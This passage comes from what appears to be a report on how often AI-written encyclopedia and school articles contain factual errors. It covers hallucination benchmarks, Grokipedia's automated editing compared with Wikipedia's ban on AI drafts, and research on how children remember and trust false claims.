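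Models have improved greatly on this test. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and, based on its hallucination rate of 81%, about 49% wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page from September 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with a net score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1 was one point behind, with 67% right and about 24% wrong. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after that change are not comparable.

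These percentages don't predict how often a children's article on volcanoes will be wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult, whereas a children's article consists mostly of well-known facts. In Saeed and Razniewski's audit, models also wrote from memory, but on subjects that Wikipedia covers. The evidence refuted only 1.2% of one model's claims, though it neither confirmed nor refuted almost a third of them.

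Summarisation tests measure how well a model sticks to a given text. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the information in each one. Its software scores every summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper about a fact-checking system, quotes Vectara's figures for 22 October 2026. The software flagged between 6.5% and 19.2% of the summaries by each of four new models, from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%.

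So newer models are much better at the knowledge test but no better at this one. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 4%, but Vectara's software flagged 12.1% of its summaries. The two companies use "hallucination rate" for different measures. A model can be good at admitting that it doesn't know an obscure fact and still add details when summarising a text. Vectara's result is more relevant to a publisher whose pipeline works from sources.

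Vectara's percentages are shares of summaries, which are higher than the shares of claims because one bad claim can fail a whole summary. Assuming ten claims per summary and independent errors, 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries corresponds to roughly 0.7% to 2.1% of claims. Some of the flagged claims will be true, since the rule against adding outside information applies to correct information too. The detection software also makes mistakes.

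The error rate also depends on the source text. Vectara found higher rates for long articles than for short ones, and for technical writing than for simple writing. When it switched to a harder set of articles in 2025, the same models had rates well above those on its old leaderboard. A pipeline that rewrites a short page from a geological survey should therefore do better than these figures suggest, and one that condenses a long technical report might do worse.

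### How often are people wrong?

Human-written reference works contain many errors too. In December 2005, the journal Nature published a comparison of science entries in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. The journal sent pairs of entries to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each entry came from, and got usable reviews of 42 pairs. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per entry. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Britannica rejected the results and complained, among other things, that some reviewers had seen only excerpts of its articles, but Nature refused to withdraw the comparison.

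Nature's count can't be converted into an error rate per claim, because it includes omissions and nobody counted the claims in each entry. It does show that a typical science entry in Britannica still had several problems after professional editing.

School textbooks written and edited by people have not always been more accurate. In 2001 the physicist John Hubisz and his colleagues published a review of twelve science textbooks that were popular in American middle schools, and their list of errors ran to about 500 pages. One map showed the equator passing through the southern United States. Again, we can't calculate an error rate without the total number of claims, and a 2001 review that set out to find errors is weak evidence of how carefully publishers check textbooks today.

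The most useful comparison between people and software dates from 2024. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, had its WikiCrow system search scientific papers and write encyclopedia articles about human genes that already had Wikipedia articles. Experts checked statements from both sources without knowing which source each came from. In WikiCrow's articles, 13.5% of the statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia's.

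The comparison is fair because the subjects, the experts and the definition of an error were the same for both. But it measured only whether citations supported the statements, not whether the statements were true. WikiCrow's articles were also for adults with some knowledge of biology, and the models behind it are now old. The result shows that software could write better-supported articles than volunteers in one specialised field, but a publisher can't use it to estimate how often an article for twelve-year-olds will be false.

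### Which figures can be compared?

The table lists the main results for AI-written text. Its percentages are not directly comparable because they refer to different things.

| Study | What the percentage refers to | Rate | What the model had to work with | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Messages with a factual error | 0.1% | The question, the pupil's answer and an explanation | Tutors |
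| *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* | Exercises marked as factually incorrect, after filtering | 2.2% | A topic or the learner's own material | Teachers |
| Herklotz and colleagues | Comments with at least one error | 7.0% | The correct solutions | Researchers |
| Hobbs and Hinson, quoting Vectara | Summaries with unsupported content | 6.5% to 19.2% | The full article | Software |
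| Jeong | Real citations that do not support the claim | 10.6% to 15.9% | Biomedical databases | Language models |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited sentences without support, leading models | 23% to 61% | The web | A language model |
| Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers to expert questions, two leading models | About 5% and 22% | Nothing | A language model |

Comparisons within a row of the table are mostly sound. Onweller and colleagues gave all their models the same questions and judged them in the same way, so Claude Opus 4.5 did cite better than GPT-5 Mini on that test. Two models on the same version of Vectara's leaderboard can also be compared. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because at least three things change at once.

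The unit counted has the largest effect on the reported error rate. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate per claim means that about 10% of ten-claim summaries and about 78% of 150-claim articles contain at least one error. A study that counts short messages will therefore report a much lower figure than one that counts long articles, even if the models they test make mistakes equally often per claim.

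Access to sources also affects accuracy, but more access doesn't always improve it. LearnLM had a prepared explanation for each question and made very few errors. GPT-4 had the correct solutions and still got 7% of its comments wrong. GPT-5.4 had access to the whole web, and its citations got worse as it used more of it. A short, relevant source seems to help more than a large number of sources, but no study in the table had one model write the same article under each of these conditions.

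The third difference is genre. A tutor can do its job by asking questions, and a vague message is rarely false. An encyclopedia article has to state dates, quantities and causes, all of which can be wrong. Exam comments fall somewhere between the two. Genre is the main reason to be careful with the figure from the UK trial. That figure is the most reassuring one and the only one from a trial with children, but it comes from tutoring messages, which are the least like an article.

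None of these studies had experts count the false claims in complete articles for children. The pupils in the LearnLM study were the right age, but they read chat messages. Saeed and Razniewski audited whole articles, but they used a language model to check them, and the articles were for general readers. Articles for children may contain fewer errors because their facts are better known, or more because the model has to simplify those facts. Researchers could settle this fairly easily by paying specialists to check every claim in a few hundred such articles.

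The estimate of one false claim in a hundred is a rough guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. It fits the 1.2% from Saeed and Razniewski's audit, and it lies within the range that Vectara's figures imply if a summary contains ten claims. If it is right, an article with 150 claims contains 1.5 false ones on average. About 78% of such articles would contain at least one false claim if errors came singly, and 26% if they came in groups of five. For short pages with 40 independent claims, about 33% would contain at least one. Reviewers found about three problems, including omissions, in the average Britannica entry in 2005, so an unreviewed article could be about as accurate as a respected encyclopedia and still be quite likely to teach a child something false.

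## What happened when encyclopedias dropped human editors or banned AI drafts?

Two large encyclopedias have made opposite decisions about AI text. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has a language model write, check and revise its articles. English Wikipedia's editors banned AI-generated article text five months later, largely because it takes far longer to check than to produce. Researchers have compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia on a large scale, but they mostly measured how similar the texts are and which websites they cite. Nobody seems to have published an error rate from a random sample of Grokipedia's claims, so the estimate of one false claim in a hundred has apparently not been tested on a real encyclopedia.

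### How Grokipedia works

Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles. In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) quotes Musk as saying that his team produced them by telling Grok, xAI's chatbot, to go through the top million Wikipedia articles, research each subject online, fix mistakes and add context. Articles often carry the line "Fact-checked by Grok". xAI has not published its method, so outsiders can't tell whether a separate step checked the articles or the label came from the same model that wrote them.

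By August 2026, Grokipedia's landing page claimed over 6 million articles, close to English Wikipedia's 7 million. Readers cannot edit the articles, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grok also proposes changes itself. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that in the first few months the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes.

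Decisions on suggested edits then stopped. DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, so they submitted an easy one, asking for the SpaceX article to mention that the company had sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other readers had already suggested the same update, and all of the requests were still pending. The researchers then collected 225,496 suggested edits from 34,519 pages and found no decision later than April. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and none had changed.

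Grokipedia began updating again in September after a gap of about five months, which the company has not explained. ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) describes a new version with a page of live edits. Grokipedia's automated reviewer had a backlog of 13,002 suggestions by August, although one argument for removing human review was that a reviewer's backlog keeps outdated statements online. A publisher that relies on software for corrections needs at least one person to notice when it stops working.

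Grokipedia's log of past corrections is also unreliable, so any error rate estimated from it would be wrong. Grok apparently rewrote the whole encyclopedia on 14 March, and many readers' suggestions were left without the passages they referred to. Accepted edits were relabelled as rejected, even where the articles still contained the changes. Nine of the ten edits approved in launch week for the entry on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected.

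People still do much of the work of finding mistakes. Software made 57.8% of the suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's data, and human readers made the rest. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions, or nearly 40,000 edits. Millions of minor pages have no visitors. A mistake on one of those pages harms nobody until someone reads it, but no earlier reader will have corrected it for that person.

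### Copied and rewritten articles

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 articles, or 99.8% of the encyclopedia, in its first days. They found that 56% carried a notice saying that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of Wikipedia's parent foundation, but did this research independently.)

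To compare the texts, the researchers cut each article into overlapping passages and used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical, articles with the notice scored 0.90 on average against their Wikipedia counterparts, and articles without it scored 0.77. Some articles without the notice are also straight copies. The one on the Mejia power station in India repeats Wikipedia's text, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

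The rewritten articles cite worse sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of websites whose reliability they have often discussed, and they blacklist the worst. Among articles without the notice, 11.7% cite at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. Across all of Grokipedia's articles, the figures are 5.5% and 0.6%. Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never cites it.

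Some of this gap exists because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each is more likely to include a blacklisted one. As a share of all citations, blacklisted sites are almost four times as common on Grokipedia, but they still make up only about 0.1% of the total. The list also favours Wikipedia, whose editors wrote it and try to follow it. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside ratings of websites. Wikipedia still did better, with 27.4% of its citations going to sites in the upper part of the scale, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

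Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, started from the 20,000 most-edited pages on English Wikipedia and matched 17,790 of them with Grokipedia articles. The published version, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (2026), combines several measures of wording, meaning and style into one score. The pairs fall into two clear groups, with 34% very similar and 66% quite different. Grokipedia's articles are longer on average (7,662 words against 6,280), have fewer references per thousand words, and are harder to read, which is a drawback for learners. In the less similar group, the news outlets that Grokipedia cites lean further to the right, mainly in articles on history, religion, literature and art.

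Trinity College Dublin announced this study as the largest academic analysis of Grokipedia since its launch. Triedman and Mantzarlis had already covered about fifty times as many articles, though in less depth.

The two studies found different shares of copied articles partly because heavily edited pages are not typical of Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found that the pages Grok was most likely to have rewritten by the launch were those with many references, followed by those that people were still editing and arguing over. Other things being equal, popular pages were more likely to be left unchanged. A sample of Wikipedia's most-edited pages will therefore contain a larger share of rewritten pages than the encyclopedia as a whole.

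It also means Grok concentrated on some of Wikipedia's best articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same when they used a model to grade a random subset of 30,000 articles. If the aim was to improve accuracy, this was an odd place to start, since a rewrite can do the most damage to a well-referenced article. A school publisher with a catalogue would do better to start with its thinnest pages. Rewriting does sometimes help. On Wikipedia, the career section for the Canadian actress Ellen David is one long sentence listing her films, while Grokipedia has a readable summary and a table.

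The most recent comparison, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), used articles collected in September 2026. It sorted nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of heavily revised articles by type of source. A smaller share of Grokipedia's citations went to academic and journalistic sources, and a larger share went to think tanks, campaign groups and material posted by ordinary users. Triedman and Mantzarlis had reported that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources, but they studied the launch version and classified only the hundred most-cited websites, which account for about a quarter of its citations. The newer result is probably the better guide to heavily revised articles in their current form, because that study classified every citation by the work cited and not just by the website that hosts it.

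### Why none of this is an error rate

Similarity to Wikipedia is a poor measure of accuracy, because the score rises when Grok copies a false sentence from Wikipedia and falls when Grok corrects it. Source quality is a little more informative, but a bad website can state a true fact, and an article can cite an excellent journal for something the journal never published. Mehdizadeh and colleagues say that their categories don't measure accuracy, and Hadad and colleagues don't assess it.

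*LLMPEDIA* comes closest to answering this question. Its researchers compared Grokipedia's versions of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia with articles their own system wrote from memory. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against Wikipedia and a list of 133 approved websites. The articles from the researchers' system scored as more factual than Grokipedia's.

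This result warrants caution for several reasons. The researchers were testing a rival to their own system. The most-edited articles are mostly about famous people, politics and other heavily covered subjects. Ten claims are also a small part of a 7,000-word article. More importantly, when Wikipedia is the evidence, a claim counts as supported only if Wikipedia contains it. Grok was supposed to add facts that Wikipedia lacked, so a correct addition could count against it unless one of the approved websites confirmed it.

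A proper test of Grokipedia's accuracy would take only about 133 hours of work. A researcher could pick 2,000 articles at random and spend four minutes checking one claim from each. If 1% of those claims were false, the true error rate would probably lie between about 0.6% and 1.5%. Surprisingly, nobody appears to have done this for the encyclopedia, which has 6 million articles, although several teams have measured its similarity to Wikipedia.

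### The mistakes people have found

So far, the evidence on accuracy consists of examples. Tuquero found that Grokipedia had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021, citing a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs. A 2017 page can't confirm a death in 2021, so the claim is unsupported, though Tuquero does not say that the death or its date is wrong. A simple automated check could catch this mismatch by comparing the two years.

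Other mistakes would pass a check that only confirms the cited source contains the claim. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta writes that her own Grokipedia entry included an accusation that her former team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. By her account, the accusation was fabricated, and Grokipedia cited a commentator who had spread it. The best defence would have been to exclude that source before Grok wrote anything.

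Chappell (2025), reporting for NPR, noticed that Grokipedia's article about Wikipedia put the number of English Wikipedia articles in October 2025 at more than 7 million in one place and "over 6.8 million" in another. Both can be true, but a pupil who copied the second figure would have an outdated one. A careful reader could have spotted the mismatch without knowing the subject.

Sanger's *Grokipedia* gives a more favourable account of the encyclopedia. Sanger co-founded Wikipedia and has become one of its critics. He found Grokipedia's articles long, sometimes repetitive and mostly substantial, and thought people could already learn a lot from them. He also found that his own entry gave a false reason for his conversion to Christianity.

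People tend to look up themselves first, and they know that subject better than anyone. But well-known people attract gossip and hostile commentary that school science topics don't, so examples from their entries could make Grokipedia look worse on school science than it is. The examples could also make it look better than it is, because few readers would recognise a mistake about an obscure mineral. Fact-checkers also make mistakes. PolitiFact originally reported that Grokipedia had the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony wrong, then published a correction three weeks later acknowledging that Grokipedia had been right.

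Grokipedia's mistakes may affect publishers who never intended to use it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in the answers of ChatGPT, Google's AI products and similar systems, compared with roughly 25 million to Wikipedia. If a publisher's software searches the open web for sources, it may use an unreviewed article written by one model as evidence for an article written by another. The publisher can exclude Grokipedia by adding one line to a list of blocked sources.

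### Wikipedia's ban

Wikipedia's editors had already banned generating whole new articles with a language model, and a March 2026 guideline extended the ban to any generated content, in new or existing articles. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and the great majority were in favour (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The participants were a tiny fraction of the site's volunteers, though Wikipedia usually makes its rules this way.

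Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, pointed to the problem of scale. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions without supervision, can add text all day and night. Volunteers have to check every sentence, and they can't keep up. Earlier that month, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others.

This is a good reason for Wikipedia, but it applies less to a publisher. Wikipedia accepts text from strangers who may have used any model with any sources or none, and it can't limit how much they submit. A publisher chooses its own model and sources, and it can produce fewer articles if its reviewers fall behind. It faces Wikipedia's problem if it sets its output first and hires reviewers afterwards.

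The guideline has exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition if they know both languages well enough to check the result. David Lovett, a long-standing editor whom Adair interviewed, thought the rule was still too lenient. Barkeep49, another experienced editor, supported it partly because Wikipedians care that people write their encyclopedia, a value judgement that a lower error rate would not necessarily change.

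Wikipedia's ban on AI drafts requires a human author, who can be expected to have read the source, but it doesn't require a second person to check the text. Most edits to English Wikipedia appear immediately, and other volunteers may look at them later or never. A publisher that copied the ban would still have to decide whether anyone should review its writers' work.

### A dispute over translations

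The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. In early 2026, editors of English Wikipedia complained that some of the translations contained statements that the cited sources did not support, although translation looks like the safest job to give a model because it has the complete text in front of it. In one article, about a French noble family, a citation pointed to a specific page of a book that did not discuss the family.

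The editors adopted a rule for the association's translators rather than banning the association. If a translator has received four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification, the next failure leads to a block without further warning. Other editors may then delete the blocked translator's work, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

The rule regulates results, so translators can keep using a model if they check its output carefully, but they lose the right to contribute if they are careless. It works only if somebody opens the sources, because a bad article that nobody checks earns its translator no warnings. The limit also ignores how much a person has translated. Someone who translates 500 articles is more likely to reach five failures than someone who translates five, even with a much lower error rate. A publisher that adopted a similar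 limit for its software would do better to check a fixed random share of the articles and measure the proportion that fail.

### Wiki Education's audit

The non-profit Wiki Education has the best figures on how AI text fares on Wikipedia. It ran the AI detector Pangram on 3,078 articles created by participants in its programmes, and Pangram flagged 178, or just under 6%. About half the staff spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources, and more than two-thirds failed this check. The sources usually existed and looked relevant but did not contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

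The audit looked for unsupported claims rather than false ones, so its result can't be compared with the guess of one false claim in a hundred. Also, many of the writers were students who had presumably pasted in a chatbot's answer. A system that has to find a source passage before it writes each sentence should do better.

The audit covers only articles that the detector flagged. A student who used a chatbot, opened every source and rewrote the text would be less likely to trigger the detector than one who pasted in the chatbot's text unread. The 178 articles are therefore probably among the worst uses of AI, and the failure rate for AI-assisted articles in general is probably lower than two-thirds.

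The staff also didn't check a comparable group of articles that Pangram had not flagged. Human writers also cite badly. In FutureHouse's comparison of gene articles, about a quarter of the statements from Wikipedia had citations that did not support them. If, say, 20% of the unflagged student articles would also have failed, AI use would account for less of the problem than the two-thirds figure implies. To find out, Wiki Education could mix 178 unflagged articles from the same courses with the flagged ones and have staff check them all without knowing which were which. Flagged articles probably failed much more often, given how many sentences failed in each, but the audit didn't measure the difference.

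Wiki Education changed its procedure because checking articles took so much staff time. If half the staff meant six people working full time, they spent about five hours per article that month. Contributors now have to supply supporting quotations, so the staff only need to check that each quotation is genuine and supports the sentence, rather than search the whole source to show that a claim isn't there. The requirement also deters careless use of chatbots, because a student who has to find thirty passages saves little time by having one write the article.

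### South Korea's AI textbooks

The best-known reversal in school publishing happened in South Korea, where schools began using AI digital textbooks for maths, English and computing in March 2025. The government had originally planned to make them compulsory but let schools decide during the first year. In August, after a change of government, the National Assembly reclassified them from official textbooks to supplementary materials, which schools have less reason and less money to buy.

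Factual mistakes were among the complaints, but they don't seem to have been the main cause of the failure. Teachers and parents also objected to technical faults, extra work, screen time, the handling of pupils' data and the speed of the introduction, and the new government had opposed the policy before it took office. Commercial publishers made the products and state examiners approved them before sale, while the AI mainly adapted exercises and gave feedback to individual pupils. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of text that no person has read, though it is a warning against rushing software into schools.

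## What does an undetected mistake cost a young reader?

South Korean parents could complain only about mistakes that somebody had noticed. The harm from an unnoticed mistake depends on whether the child remembers it, believes it and later uses it. Psychologists have studied each of these steps, mostly with stories, films and trivia. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having children read AI-written articles with planted errors and answer questions some weeks later, so the evidence has to come from similar experiments.

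### Older children remember more, errors included

*Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories* (Fazio and Marsh, 2008) reports an experiment in which children in their first years of school listened to stories containing both correct and incorrect facts, then took a general knowledge test. At every age, hearing a correct fact in a story helped children answer the matching question. Only the older children also gave the stories' false facts as answers, even though younger children know less.

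The older children remembered sources better than the younger ones did, so they had not simply forgotten that the false facts came from a story. Fazio and Marsh think that a correct fact activates something the child already half knows, while a false one requires a new memory, which older children are better at forming.

These were spoken stories, and all the children were still young. The effect could be stronger for a twelve-year-old reading an encyclopedia, who has more reason to believe the text than a child hearing a story, but that is a guess. *The malleability of developmental trends* reports a similar age pattern for a different kind of memory. Children of six and seven, children of eleven and twelve, and adults watched a video and then received misinformation about details that it hadn't shown. The older children and the adults accepted more of it than the youngest children did.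 Most earlier studies of this type had found that people become less suggestible with age, so it isn't certain that older children are generally worse off, but there is little reason to assume that they grow out of the problem.

Readers can pick up an error from a text even when they already know the right answer. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, participants answered general knowledge questions two weeks before they read stories with errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". On a later test they repeated errors from the stories, even on questions they had earlier answered correctly and with the highest confidence. Reading the errors had as large an effect for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

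Marsh and Fazio tried three ways to stop students from repeating errors they had read in stories. Warning the students that the stories contained mistakes didn't help. Neither did giving some of them stories written for eleven- and twelve-year-olds, which were meant to leave them more attention for spotting errors. The students repeated fewer errors only when they had to press a key each time they detected one, and even then they repeated some. A notice at the top of an article that it may contain mistakes would therefore probably do little, but an exercise that asks pupils to find the mistake might do more.

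### What repetition adds

People tend to believe a statement more when they have heard or read it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Fazio and Sherry (2020), in *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development*, tested for it in 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. They describe the procedure in *How Repetition Affects What Kids and Adults Believe* (2021), an article for children. Participants first heard that a character called Ruby the Robot knew a lot about some things and not much about others. Ruby then read out 24 statements about nature, half of them false. After a minute or so of puzzles, Ruby read out the same 24 statements and 24 new ones, and the participants judged whether each was true.

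All three groups rated repeated statements as true more often than new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Repetition made even adults more likely to believe that wasps make honey. The effect was similar at all three ages, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020). The groups were small and the delay was only a minute, but in experiments with adults, repeated trivia still seemed truer a week later. The second encounter with a statement raised belief the most, and further repetitions added less.

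A mistake that a pipeline repeats is worse than the number of affected articles suggests. Suppose a pipeline gives the wrong year for Krakatoa's eruption in its articles on volcanoes, Indonesia and tsunamis. A child who reads two of them sees the same wrong date twice, and the second article seems to confirm the first. If different people had written the articles, the second would probably have had the right year, and the child might have noticed the conflict.

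### Can children tell which sources to trust?

Children start to judge their sources early. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), three- and four-year-olds watched films in which two women named familiar objects, sometimes wrongly. One might call a spoon a duck. The women then gave different made-up names to objects the children didn't know, and the children chose which name to believe.

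When one woman had been right three times out of four and the other never, four-year-olds accepted the more accurate woman's new word 80% of the time. Three-year-olds did so 50% of the time, as they would by guessing. The three-year-olds preferred one woman only if she had made no mistakes. In a second experiment, four-year-olds also believed a woman who had been right 75% of the time over one who had been right 25%. Corriveau, one of the researchers, and other colleagues report that such preferences last until the next day and even the next week.

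The children could track who was accurate because they knew what a spoon was. As Corriveau and colleagues point out elsewhere, people make many claims that a child cannot check. A child cannot check most of the 150 claims in an article about volcanoes. Even if she could keep a perfect record of how often a source was right, she would trust an article in which 99 claims out of 100 were true, and it would deserve her trust compared with most of what she could read instead. But she would then believe the false claim too, because knowing that a source is usually right doesn't help her tell which claim is false.

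Children are more likely to accept a doubtful claim in print than in speech. In *Children's detection of online misinformation*, Shtulman, Stoll and colleagues (2025) review experiments in which children saw an animal that looked mostly like a bird and partly like a fish. Children who only heard that it was a fish insisted that it was a bird, but children who saw the written label "fish" accepted the label. In another study they cite, children searching online avoided websites with typos but hardly minded one that described seals as bright green. Language models rarely make typos, so their text usually lacks the warning sign these children used.

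Children don't trust machines blindly, though. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play an online word-guessing game with a robot or a woman. The partner suggested four right answers and then four wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children and the adults did, and became even more sceptical after the errors. They kept their trust for longer if a robot apologised for its mistakes. In a study by Li and Yow, which Koh describes in *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*, younger preschoolers trusted an inaccurate person more than an inaccurate robot.

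In Flanagan and colleagues' game, the children found out after every guess whether the suggestion had been right. An article gives no such feedback, and a publisher's page doesn't look machine-made the way a robot does. Children's doubts about machines can help them only if they know that a machine wrote the text.

The evidence on children and chatbots is thinner. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student poster from the University of Michigan, children picked a doctor over a chatbot for health questions in 98% of responses, but an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot in only 60%. Bakhtiari and Girouard report in *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* that, among children aged 7 to 14, younger children spotted errors less often than older ones. The pair had collected about half of their data, and the errors were grammatical, so the result is weak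 evidence of how well children spot false facts. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children built their own chatbots. Middle school pupils trusted theirs more than its design quality justified, while high school pupils' trust matched the quality more closely. The two groups also had different lessons and settings, so age may not explain the difference.

Encountering errors may also teach children to check claims. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, describes two experiments by Orticio and colleagues with 122 children aged four to seven. Children who had seen false statements about animals looked at more evidence before they accepted a new claim about aliens. Orticio argues that adults should give children practice in checking instead of trying to remove every falsehood from what they see online. This is a good argument for teaching children to check, but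 it does little to excuse an inaccurate article, because the children in the experiment could recognise the false statements, while publishers worry about errors that children can't recognise.

### Learners who studied with planted errors

The experiment closest to the publisher's problem used adults. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were studying. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the main figures. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They had an online textbook, a search engine, and a button under every answer for reporting problems, and they received a small payment for using the button.

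Participants had, on average, about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the share noticed could be higher than 15%, though the low scores suggest that it wasn't much higher. Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is a poor method for beginners. Others trusted the chatbot more than themselves. The errors did the most harm to participants with little prior knowledge and to women, and non-native English speakers were less likely to report them.

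The drop in scores is alarming, but it doesn't transfer directly to articles. The errors were in the topics participants were practising, and someone who learns a wrong rule in statistics will get every problem that depends on it wrong, whereas a child who reads the wrong date for Krakatoa may never need the date. The scores also come from practice problems during the study session, so they don't measure what participants still believed a month later. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On the other hand, a twelve-year-old knows less than these participants and isn't paid to find mistakes.

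Learners behave similarly when the errors are not planted. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tracks people who used a language model in courses on game theory and Python. It gives examples of plausible but wrong answers, one of which a participant adopted.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) then tried two remedies in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. With a chatbot that gave shorter answers, people noticed more of its logical errors but didn't consult other sources more often. With a chatbot that always sounded uncertain, they adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

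Constant uncertainty makes people doubt right answers too. Shtulman and colleagues asked 135 children aged 4 to 12 to judge whether news stories were real or fake, and gave some of them a short tutorial on judging either a story's plausibility or its source. The tutorial made the children more sceptical of all the news, including real stories, and no better at telling real from fake. Adults did improve after the tutorial on sources, probably because they know more about who publishes news. If a warning on an article has the same effect on a child, she will trust the 99 true claims less, as well as the false one.

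### Can a correction undo the damage?

When a publisher corrects a page, a child who has already read the mistake sees the correction only if she returns.

If a teacher or a later text does reach the child, the best-known way to correct the mistake is a refutation text, which states the mistaken idea, says plainly that it is wrong and explains what is true. One might read, "Many people think that volcanoes form only where two plates meet. That is wrong. Hawaii's volcanoes stand in the middle of a plate, above a very hot part of the Earth's mantle." Texts like this usually correct misconceptions better than texts that give only the right explanation. They are most useful for common misconceptions, because authors can't prepare them for errors they can't predict, such as new ones made by a model.

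A correction also has to repeat the myth to refute it, and some researchers have worried that this makes the myth more familiar and therefore easier to believe. False statements can also become more persuasive with time, as those in a story did in one line of research with adults, where they were more persuasive two weeks after reading than immediately after. For this reason, Ecker and colleagues (2020) tested corrections both immediately and after a delay when they compared corrections told as stories with plain ones. The stories worked no better, so a publisher can write a plain correction and put its effort into getting people to see it, for instance by leaving a note on the page instead of silently changing the sentence.

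### Which mistakes matter most?

The table sorts mistakes by what could happen if a child believes them, from least to most serious. The order of the last two is debatable.

| Mistake | Example | Possible result | What the ranking rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or name | "Krakatoa erupted in 1838." | A wrong answer in a quiz | Evidence that children repeat such errors; judgement that the harm is small |
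| Wrong concept | "It is summer when the Earth is closest to the sun." | Trouble with later lessons that build on it | Partly evidence, from adults studying statistics |
| False statement about a living person or a group | "The mayor went to prison for fraud." | Harm to a person's reputation, or prejudice | Judgement |
| Wrong advice about medicines, chemicals or water | "Clear stream water is safe to drink." | Illness or injury | Judgement, supported by medicine and chemistry |

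There is a fairly strong case that errors in concepts matter more than errors in dates. Participants in Li and colleagues' study lost about half their score when the chatbot misled them about the topic they were practising. Nobody has followed children long enough to see how much a wrong concept affects later lessons, but a wrong date seems unlikely to do comparable damage.

Wrong explanations are also harder to notice. Herklotz and colleagues divided GPT-4's errors in exam comments into two groups. Some were easy to spot, as when the model added birds and fishes to a question about dogs and cats. Others were convincing but wrong explanations, which give a student a false idea with no sign that anything is wrong. Herklotz and colleagues assumed that the second group does more lasting harm, but did not measure it. They also thought an error can help a student who notices it and works out the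 right answer.

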